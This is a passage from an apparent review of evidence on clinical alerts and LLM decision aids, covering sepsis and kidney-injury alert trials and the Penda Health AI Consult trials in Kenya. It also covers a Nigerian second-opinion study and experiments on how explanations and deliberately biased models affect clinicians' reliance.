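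| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Specificity | PPV | Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 83% | 13% | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 88% | 26% | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 94% | 25% | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 96% | 20% | 21 |

The new version did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients and at the same sensitivity, the old version's PPV was 7% to 14%. MetroHealth has less than half Michigan's rate of sepsis but a higher PPV, because the model flagged 4% of patients without sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 17% at Michigan.

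The PPV in the table counts each patient once, at the first score above the cut-off, and gives the share who developed sepsis at any later point in the stay. The last column counts every score above the cut-off, and the software calculates a new score every 15 minutes. A hospital can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces interruptions but does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

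The 60% sensitivity was also calculated without some patients. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if a blood count was not yet available, so they excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there and between 48% and 54% at the other three sites.

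By August 2025, 731 hospitals in 95 organisations used the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the old one. The validation did not examine whether either version improved survival.

### Prompt responses to TREWS

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning tool for sepsis developed at Johns Hopkins University, has a better reputation. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes a 285-bed hospital where TREWS replaced a rule-based pop-up. In 2022, Adams and colleagues published a study of TREWS at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises the main result, from 6,877 patients with sepsis. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply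 that about 14.3% of patients died after a prompt confirmation, compared with 17.6% of the others.

*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this rare prospective evidence that an AI alert can affect patients' outcomes. But the alert went out for the patients in both groups. The groups differed in how quickly a clinician responded, which was decided by the clinicians rather than the researchers.

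Statistical adjustment compares patients whose records show similar ages, blood results and other illnesses. It cannot correct for differences that nobody recorded. Suppose two patients have the same blood results, but one has a fever and an infected wound, while the other is confused and has heart failure that could explain those results. A doctor will confirm the first patient's alert at once, and would have treated him just as quickly without it. The doctor will take longer to confirm the second patient's alert because the diagnosis is uncertain, and that uncertainty itself puts the patient at risk.

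A difference like this could produce the whole result. Suppose 12% of patients with obvious sepsis die and 20% of those with unclear sepsis die, regardless of how clinicians respond to the alert. If obvious cases make up 70% of the promptly confirmed group and 30% of the other group, mortality will be 14.4% in the prompt group and 17.6% in the other. That is a gap of 3.2 points, even though prompt confirmation did not prevent any deaths in this example.

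Staffing can bias the comparison in the same way, because a ward with enough nurses answers alerts sooner and also provides other care sooner. But if clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, the prompt group will contain more people who are likely to die, and the study will understate the benefit. The 3.3-point difference is therefore compatible with a large benefit from TREWS or with none.

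Random assignment removes the problem because chance decides which patients have the alert. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a cluster-randomised trial of another machine-learning alert at a hospital in Thailand. The researchers randomised patients in groups rather than individually. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% without it. This is better evidence than the TREWS study that an alert can speed up treatment, though faster treatment may not reduce deaths.

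### Kidney-injury alerts and deaths at non-teaching hospitals

The measured effect of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, can depend heavily on study design. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes with alerts, while three randomised trials suggested less benefit and possibly some harm.

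The biggest warning comes from a trial by Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, which randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island to usual care with or without an alert. The software applied a simple rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For patients in the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the record. It linked to a list of low-risk tests but recommended no treatment. Once a clinician had agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis, the pop-up did not appear again for that clinician for 48 hours.

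The alerts changed clinicians' behavior slightly. Clinicians ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of patients with an alert and 34.8% of those without, and recorded the kidney injury in the problem list for 70% and 63%. Patients did not measurably benefit. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or suffered worse kidney injury. The same clinicians often treated patients in both groups, so what they learned from the alerts may have improved usual care and hidden a small benefit.

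At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 in the usual-care group (8.6%). At the usual-care rate, about 27 fewer patients in the alert group would have died. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

Before any patient at the affected hospitals had entered the trial, Wilson and colleagues planned to test whether the effect differed between hospitals. But they divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results, which made them more likely to find a striking difference. The difference in deaths is still large enough (p = 0.001) to be hard to explain by chance.

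Wilson and colleagues had warned that an alert for a condition without a proven treatment might prompt unnecessary or even harmful actions. Extra fluids could have contributed to the deaths, because they can cause overload. Fluid orders rose by less than four percentage points across the trial, while deaths at the non-teaching hospitals rose by seven percentage points. If fluid orders rose by a similar amount at those hospitals, they could not account for all the extra deaths, even if every additional order had been fatal. The researchers found no sign that any practice they measured explained the harm.

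Staffing might also matter. Teaching hospitals have trainees and supervisors who check each other's decisions, so a hasty response to an alert may be less likely to reach the patient. The trial cannot confirm this, because its two non-teaching hospitals may differ from its four teaching hospitals in many other ways.

The safety board had little chance of detecting the problem during the trial because it reviewed results for all six hospitals together, and the two non-teaching hospitals supplied only 13% of the patients. The ethics boards had classed the trial as minimal risk and waived consent, partly because they thought the alert was unlikely to affect patients' welfare.

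A later meta-analysis by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of kidney injury and with more dialysis, but not with lower mortality.

Alerts that point to one specific action may work better. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts for patients with kidney injury who were taking drugs that could make it worse. Zoler reports in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression* that clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs, but that outcomes improved only in a subgroup of the more than 5,000 participants.

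### Two trials in 2026

A decision aid for chronic kidney disease in China also made little difference, although some measures of care improved in both arms of the trial. Xizi Zheng and colleagues randomly assigned 30 primary care centres, with 3,390 patients, to have the aid or not (summarised in HealthDay, 2026). Kidney specialists trained the staff in both arms. Over six months, the share of patients with a recorded diagnosis rose by 21.4 percentage points at centres with the aid and by 27.9 points at centres without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cholesterol control and the use of two recommended types of drug improved about equally in both arms. Blood pressure and blood sugar control did not improve.

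Without the control centres, the 21.4-point improvement would have looked like the software's effect. The training probably explains much of it, though staff may also try harder when they know researchers are watching. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such aids should include alerts that interrupt the doctor. Such alerts might make an aid harder to overlook, but the American kidney-injury alert interrupted doctors and did not help their patients.

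Clinicians can also ignore an aid by never opening it. A four-week study in *Nature Medicine* tested SHAKED, which uses several LLMs to advise emergency physicians. The study followed 1,138 patients in two parallel emergency units, only one of which had the system. Yesil (2026) reports in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* that expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But use fell from 68% to 30% over the study, and the odds that a physician would open the software dropped by 28% with each additional hour on shift.

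Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The effect on the odds compounds over a shift. A physician who starts with a 68% chance of opening the software has odds of about 2.1 to 1. Five hours later, the odds are about 0.4 to 1, or a 29% chance.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the timing alone does not establish the cause. Later in a shift, physicians may have more patients waiting, or may already know most of their patients and have fewer questions. The odds of physicians using the system were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they used it where they thought it might help.

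Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, and consultation times did not differ significantly. *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (Ynetnews, 2026) reports the developers' claim that the system had cut the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for specialists by 25 minutes. A before-and-after comparison could produce such figures if the hospital had also made other changes, so comparing units operating at the same time is the better test. The two units may still have differed in ways unrelated to the software.

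### How jurors judge an override

A clinician who overrides an alert leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use. To study how this might affect a malpractice case, Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked American adults to act as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. They kept the radiologist's mistake the same but varied whether an AI system had been available and whether it had found the abnormality.

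Participants were more likely to side with the patient when the AI had found what the radiologist missed than when the AI had missed it too. They tended to be more lenient toward the radiologist when they also learned how often the AI was wrong. Participants responded individually to short written cases, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and discusses the evidence, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

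Jurors in a malpractice case over an ignored alert see only a patient for whom the alert was right. At Michigan, 12% of the patients flagged for sepsis had it, so a doctor who dismissed every alert would have been right about seven patients in eight, but none of those seven would have had a reason to sue. A doctor who worries about a lawsuit therefore has a reason to act on alerts she thinks are false. If doctors at Michigan had acted on every alert, they would have investigated 6,128 patients without sepsis to find 843 with it, and would probably have given unnecessary antibiotics to some of the patients without it.

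## Language-model advice from test cases to working clinics

A ward alert usually concerns one condition, whereas an LLM can comment on a whole case. The first well-known trial of such advice found almost no effect. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians written test cases and let half of them use GPT-4 along with their usual references. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

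The obvious explanation is under-reliance. If we treat the scores as shares of right answers, the formula for assisted accuracy gives a rough estimate of its extent. Physicians would have accepted only about 9% of GPT-4's corrections if they never gave up a right answer for wrong advice, and about a quarter if they gave up half of their right answers when GPT-4 was wrong. The trial did not record physicians' initial judgements, so its data cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

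The physicians may also never have received the good advice. The researchers gave GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while the physicians typed whatever they chose, and some probably asked narrow questions, as they would with a search engine. The scoring gave credit for listing the findings for and against each diagnosis, which a model does immediately and a busy physician may skip. The result could also be due to chance, because with 50 participants the true effect could have been anywhere from a loss of four points to a gain of eight.

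Some later trials with test cases found large gains. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial of 58 physicians, those with an LLM scored 71.4% and those with conventional resources scored 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports that 77.5% of top diagnoses were correct with an LLM and 32.4% without. However, in a randomised trial of Prof. Valmed, an LLM that European regulators have cleared for diagnosis, physicians worked faster on rheumatology cases but were no more accurate (MedPage Today, 2026). An aid has more errors to correct when people do badly without it, which may explain part of this variation, though the trials also used different cases and models.

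Feuerriegel, in *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy*, pooled 15 studies from before July 2025, with 498 physicians. The average gain was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.29), which would put a typical physician with an LLM ahead of about 58% of physicians without one. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) report in *AI CONSILIUM* that two meta-analyses from 2026 also found better average results with LLMs on several diagnostic measures. The effects varied widely between models, study designs and cases, and there was a substantial risk that unfavourable results had gone unpublished.

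Few studies have gone beyond test cases. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies of LLMs in clinical medicine up to September 2025. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer with three years of academic training and a supervised internship. In 2024 Penda gave its officers a button that requested an LLM's comments on the current visit. They used it in about 60% of visits and often ignored correct comments.

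Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the second version of this tool, AI Consult, which officers do not have to request. Whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The model returns one of three signals:

- Green is a tick and means no concerns.
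- Yellow is a bell that the officer can open or ignore.
- Red is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, although she does not have to change anything.

In one example, a red pop-up led a clinician to remove an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda adjusted the threshold for red several times. Missing vital signs always trigger a red alert, but early versions also flagged so many gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed that rule.

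From late January to mid-April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The software also ran for the other half, but they could not see its signals. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 of those visits.

| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the main period |
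|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In absolute terms, visits with the tool had about 5.5 fewer diagnostic errors and seven fewer treatment errors per 100 during the main period. These figures imply that the panel found treatment errors in roughly 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Rates this high suggest a strict standard, incomplete records or both. Two physicians rating the same record agreed on whether it contained an error only somewhat more often than expected by chance. Such random disagreement tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one.

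The results also depended on a lot of work by Penda's managers. In the first month, officers ended about 35% to 40% of visits with an unresolved red, whether or not they could see the signals. Managers who sat with clinicians found that the software often responded too slowly, and engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. Some officers wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy, so Penda coached them to write during the visit. It appointed an experienced user at each clinic to help colleagues, and told every officer how often she left a red unresolved and how she ranked. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red then fell to 20% among officers who could see the signals and stayed at 40% among the others.

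Korom and colleagues credit this campaign with the larger reductions in errors after the first month. That is plausible, but the faster software and revised prompts arrived at about the same time. The difference between the two periods could also be due to chance, because the confidence intervals for treatment errors overlap. The interval runs from a 3% increase to an 11% reduction in the first month, and from a 7% to an 18% reduction afterwards.

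Treatment errors were least common in visits that ended with a green signal for treatment, but they were still frequent. The panel found them in 68% of visits that ended in red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. A green tick is therefore weak reassurance. An officer who takes it as approval may make an error of omission, as a radiologist may when software leaves a cancer unmarked.

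Patients did not report a clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, and several of its employees were among the investigators.

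### The randomised trial of patients' outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough test of whether patients benefited. The cluster-randomised trial assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52 officers) or without it (51), so all of an officer's patients were in the same arm. It enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

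The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or a harmful prescription. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and six Kenyan family physicians decided which events met the definition. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which officers had the tool.

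Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the aid (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). These counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, meaning slightly higher odds of failure with the aid. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), and a ratio below 1 favours the aid.

The two results can point in opposite directions if the arms had different mixes of patients. In the invented example below, clinic A has sicker patients than clinic B, and most patients in the aid arm happen to be at clinic A.

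| Treatment failures | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 75 of 3,000 (2.5%) |
| Clinic B | 48 of 3,000 (1.6%) | 12 of 1,000 (1.2%) |
| Both clinics | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) |

The aid reduces treatment failures by about a quarter at each clinic, yet the combined failure rate is higher with the aid because three quarters of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where treatment fails more often. An adjusted analysis, which compares patients within each clinic, shows the reduction.

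The arms of the real trial were also spread unevenly across clinics. The Kawangware clinic contributed 329 patients with the aid and 24 without it, while the Pipeline clinic contributed 90 and 585. Randomisation balances large groups well, but the trial had only 103 officers across 16 clinics, an average of six or seven per clinic. The adjustment also allowed for differences between individual officers. If a few busy officers in the AI arm had unusually many failures for reasons unrelated to the aid, they would raise the raw count much more than the adjusted estimate. How much of the shift came from clinics and how much from officers cannot be determined from the published totals.

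The adjusted result is the better estimate, and Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinics and officers in all their analyses, so they did not give the main outcome special treatment. The result still doesn't establish a benefit, because it corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in failures from 2% to 1%, and it could easily miss a smaller one. The estimates favoured the aid at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

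The comparison may also understate the aid's effect. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control arm had probably used AI Consult for weeks. They may have kept habits they learned from it. A configuration error also briefly gave some control officers access again.

Results on other measures were mixed. Reviewers of 2,000 visits rated the diagnosis, notes and treatment plan more highly with the aid, with odds ratios of about 1.7 for all three. But the trial found no clear difference in the use of antibiotics for fever, the use of malaria drugs, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and malnutrition. After adjustment, average spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents per patient lower with the aid, which is more than the LLM's cost of four cents. Fourteen patients with the aid and 17 without it died or went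 to hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the aid. These numbers are too small to rule out rare harm.

### Which red alerts officers followed

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%. The table combines the counts from the trial's diagram of these decisions.

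| Reviewers' rating of the advice | Number | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate | 918 | 180 (20%) | 532 (58%) | 206 (22%) |
| Neutral | 40 | 6 (15%) | 25 (63%) | 9 (23%) |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | 9 (21%) | 16 (38%) | 17 (40%) |

Officers rejected 40% of the unsafe advice and 22% of the safe advice, so they filtered it to some extent. But they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice, and they followed at least part of the unsafe advice in 25 of 42 cases. These rates are imprecise because so few pieces of advice were unsafe.

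The reviewers judged 71.6% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. In 701 of these 716 cases, the officer had followed the advice only partly or not at all. In the other 15, she had followed advice that she should have questioned. By the reviewers' standard, under-reliance was far more common than over-reliance. This is partly because the advice was seldom bad, so an officer who ignored all of it would have been wrong most of the time.

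The standard may be too harsh on the officers. The reviewers judged the decisions afterwards from records, whereas the officer saw the patient and might have known that he could not afford a test or had already taken a drug. In the survey for the earlier study, one clinician complained of getting a red for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient vomited everything he swallowed. The reviewers also counted as unjustified 487 of the 573 decisions to follow a recommendation only in part, although an officer who adopts the important half of a long recommendation may have chosen sensibly.

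Because the review covered only red alerts, it does not reveal how often the model gave a green tick to a dangerous plan.

### A second opinion in two Nigerian clinics

Ratings by someone who has examined the same patient avoid some of these difficulties. For the working paper *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) collected such ratings at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in the first half of 2025. The study covered 660 patient visits and 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas.

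A health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM then commented on the plan, and the worker could revise it. Next, a physician at the clinic examined the same patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient. Afterwards, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans without being told which was which. The workers' plans never affected anyone's care, so the researchers could compare both plans with what the physician had found. Until late February, an error in the record system caused physicians always to see the unrevised plan first, so the analysis of their ratings uses only later visits.

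After seeing the LLM's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and diagnoses for 41%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the LLM had helped them provide better care.

The physicians who had examined the patients saw little improvement in the revised plans. They found an error in 64% of the first plans, and the revisions reduced this by about one percentage point, with a margin of error of three points. The share of plans missing a medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38%, but useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. For about half of the patients, the physicians expected the two plans to do equal harm. For the rest, they preferred the revised plan only slightly more often than the first.

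Three academic physicians who worked from the written notes saw more improvement than the on-site physicians did. They reviewed 59 patients, with two reviewers per patient, and found errors in 63% of the first plans. The rate was about 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a reduction of less than four points, which could be due to chance. The researchers had chosen these patients because the on-site ratings showed serious expected harm or a large change between plans, so the figures do not represent the clinics' patients in general.

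Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure. The LLM's instructions described it as a low priority unless the patient had signs of severe heart disease, but in a sample response about a patient with a painful joint, the first recommendation was to recheck and treat her blood pressure. The academic physicians gave more credit for such additions than the on-site physicians did. The academic physicians, who had more training, may have understood the long-term risk better. The on-site physicians may have known that a particular patient had come about something else and was unlikely to take tablets for years.

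Laboratory tests provided a check independent of anyone's opinion. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The table shows how many patients each plan would have tested. It counts patients without relevant symptoms as negative.

| Condition and result | Patients | Worker's first plan | Revised plan | On-site physician |
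|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria, positive | 15 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Malaria, negative | 560 | 300 | 278 | 129 |
| Urinary infection, positive | 15 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Urinary infection, negative | 339 | 25 | 38 | 11 |
| Anaemia, positive | 49 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Anaemia, negative | 400 | 37 | 60 | 16 |

Altogether, the first plans would have tested 19 of the 79 positive patients and the revised plans 20. The LLM's advice reduced unnecessary malaria tests but added other tests, mostly for patients who turned out not to need them. The one patient with malaria who lost a planned test did so because a worker misapplied the advice, which was to make sure the test was positive before treating. She removed the test and kept the drug. The share of cases in which a patient would have received the wrong treatment, or none when one was needed, also barely changed.

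The table also shows a weakness in using the on-site physicians as the standard. The physicians ordered tests for only 16 of the 79 positive patients, fewer than the health workers did, although they ordered far fewer unnecessary tests. Some advice that moved a plan away from the physician's may therefore have been good.

With that caveat, the study gives the most detailed evidence on whether clinicians filter an LLM's advice. The model made 3.8 recommendations for change per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify them and found that 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the rest had an unclear effect. Workers followed 34% of all recommendations, including 37% of those that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

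They judged advice about prescriptions better than advice about laboratory tests. For prescriptions, they followed 52% of the recommendations that moved toward the physician's choice and 35% of those that moved away from it. For laboratory tests the figures were 48% and 45%, so they could barely tell which tests were worthwhile, even though they had been told in training that the feedback might be wrong. The bad recommendations came from the model itself, unlike those in experiments where researchers insert errors on purpose.

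### Why better notes need not mean better care

In both Kenyan studies and the Nigerian one, reviewers who read the records preferred those written with an LLM's help, but evidence from the patients showed little or no improvement. This may be partly because the LLM and the reviewer read the same text. An officer who gets a red alert about a missing follow-up plan can clear it by typing "return in three days", which improves the record whether or not she tells the patient to come back.

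The officers using AI Consult had a particular reason to improve their notes, because their managers tracked how many alerts they left unresolved. By the end of the 2025 study, their median note was about 600 characters long, compared with 490 in the other group. Korom and colleagues found a 13% reduction in treatment errors when physicians rated the visits and a 21.5% reduction when GPT-4.1 rated them. They suggest that the difference may reflect Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it, since an LLM had also assessed the notes as the officers wrote them.

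A reviewer also cannot notice what nobody recorded, and neither can the LLM. If a health worker never asks about weight loss, a plan for indigestion may look complete and consistent. Abaluck and colleagues tested how much this mattered by giving the model the physician's account of the symptoms and examination instead of the worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made about 1.2 recommendations per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's, down from 1.3. Missing information therefore explains only a small part of the unhelpful advice.

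Better decisions may barely change short-term outcomes, because most primary care patients recover anyway. Reviewers in Kenya found treatment errors in about half of visits, but treatment failed for only 2% of patients in the later trial, so at most about one error in 25 could have led to a failure within two weeks. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did, there would be about three fewer per 1,000 patients, a difference the trial was far too small to detect. Its result is compatible with a benefit of this size, but also with better notes and no benefit to patients.

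Short-term outcomes can also fail to show benefits or make bad care look good. Treating high blood pressure may prevent a stroke ten years later but does nothing measurable in 14 days. In the 2025 Kenyan study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients who expect an antibiotic may be more satisfied when they get one, so a tool that stops unnecessary prescriptions could make some patient-reported results worse.

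### Newer models and other clinicians

GPT-4o was already old when the 2026 trial's results appeared, and newer models give better answers on written cases. Bokov and colleagues compared second opinions from eight models on published hospital cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, scored highest on every part of the assessment. An LLM calibrated against physicians' ratings scored the opinions, and the relevant facts in each case had already been collected.

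How much a better model helps depends on what clinicians do with its advice. The Nigerian workers followed good and bad recommendations at nearly the same rate, about 35%. If clinicians follow right and wrong advice equally often at that rate, their accuracy with the model moves only 35% of the way from their own accuracy to the model's. A worker who is right about 50% of patients would reach 53.5% with a model that is right about 60%, and 64% with one that is right about 90%, still 26 points below the better model. Clinicians might follow a better model more often after using it for a while, but they might then also accept more of its remaining errors.

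The clinicians in these studies had less training than physicians, so they make more errors that an aid could correct but may also be less able to recognise bad advice. In Nigeria, the workers would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician, so many cases were harder than those they usually manage alone. The Kano results are therefore weak evidence of how an experienced physician would handle the same advice.

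Penda is also an unusual setting. It already audited its officers' work and gave them regular feedback, which probably left less room for improvement than in a poorly equipped public clinic. But its managers also monitored AI Consult and coached officers to use it, so a clinic without that support might see results closer to those of Penda's first month.

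## What reduces misplaced reliance

The coaching at Penda pushed clinicians to act on more of the software's advice. Most other proposed remedies aim to stop clinicians from following wrong advice, but a remedy that makes them more cautious in general also makes them reject more correct advice. Whether it helps depends on how accurate the aid is. The clinician in the earlier example is right about 800 of 1,000 patients unaided and accepts half of the advice that contradicts her. An aid that is right 90% of the time gives her correct advice on 180 of the patients she would get wrong, and wrong advice on 80 of those she would get right. If a warning cuts the share of contradicting advice she accepts from 50% to 30%, she avoids 16 new errors but misses 36 corrections, and her accuracy falls from 85% to 83%. With an aid that is right only 70% of the time, the same warning would raise her accuracy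 from 75% to 77%.

A remedy for a good aid therefore has to reduce acceptance of wrong advice more than acceptance of right advice. With the 90% aid, it must cut acceptance of wrong advice by more than 2.25 percentage points for every point it cuts from acceptance of right advice. Few studies have checked for this. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of what changes clinicians' use of AI, and only 13 of them analysed right and wrong advice separately.

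Presenting AI advice in neutral wording should reduce over-reliance, but it may also increase under-reliance. In one experiment in the review, people agreed with an AI more often when it told them what to do than when it gave them neutral information. Teaching clinicians about AI has no clear benefit. In two studies that Jackson and colleagues cite, greater knowledge of AI made no difference to clinicians' decisions or made them worse. In the first trial by Qazi's group, flawed advice still made physicians less accurate after they had taken a 20-hour course.

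### Explanations

Explanations are meant to help clinicians accept well-reasoned advice and reject poorly reasoned advice. The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to let clinicians review the logic of medical AI, according to Malcom and Smith in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested the idea with 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read test cases about patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two cases without AI and six with an AI model's ratings. Three of the six had ratings from a reasonably accurate model, and the rest had ratings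 from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased, such as one that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over.

Some participants, chosen at random, also saw an explanation, which was a heatmap on the X-ray highlighting the areas behind the model's rating. Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that level in percentage points.

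| Model | Rating only (231 clinicians) | Rating and heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. Adding heatmaps recovered about two of those points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval also includes useful effects, since a gain of seven points would have undone most of the harm. But clinicians with heatmaps were still far less accurate than they had been without AI.

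For patients over 80, the heatmaps could give a clue to the model's bias by highlighting areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. To use this clue, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that the model was using it to infer the patient's age, discount the rating, and then work out the diagnosis themselves. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, so many had no reason to look for such a clue.

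Different types of explanation can have different effects. A 2024 experiment compared two types in 220 American physicians, including 132 radiologists. Each physician read eight archived chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis that supposedly came from an AI. Six of the eight suggestions were correct. Some physicians saw a box around the suspicious area, while others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's own. Human radiologists had prepared all the suggestions and explanations.

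When the advice was right, physicians who saw the box were right 93% of the time, and those who saw the typical X-ray were right 85% of the time. When the advice was wrong, the figures were 24% and 26%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians also agreed with the advice faster when it came with a box, whether it was right or wrong, which suggests that the box did more to persuade them than to help them check the advice. The box was still the better design on balance, because if these rates held in practice, it would give higher accuracy with any aid that was right more than about a quarter of the time. The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it cannot show whether either type was better than none.

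An explanation is most useful when checking it takes much less effort than solving the case. One of the eight X-rays showed a rib fracture, which is hard to find among two dozen ribs but fairly easy to confirm once someone has pointed to it. When the advice was right, physicians found the fracture in 64% of readings with a box and 46% with a typical X-ray. If a prescribing aid recommends a lower dose because of this morning's kidney result, the doctor can check that number. A heatmap over a cloudy patch of lung saves her no work, because she has to interpret the patch either way.

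Wrong advice is a harder problem, even when its explanation is easy to check. A misplaced box can show a physician that the advice is wrong, but she still has to find the fracture herself. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, an interview study of radiologists who had used AI to judge how far a cancer had spread, found a similar limit. An explanation that let them verify individual lesions helped them catch errors about those lesions but did not help them evaluate how the software had arrived at the overall stage.

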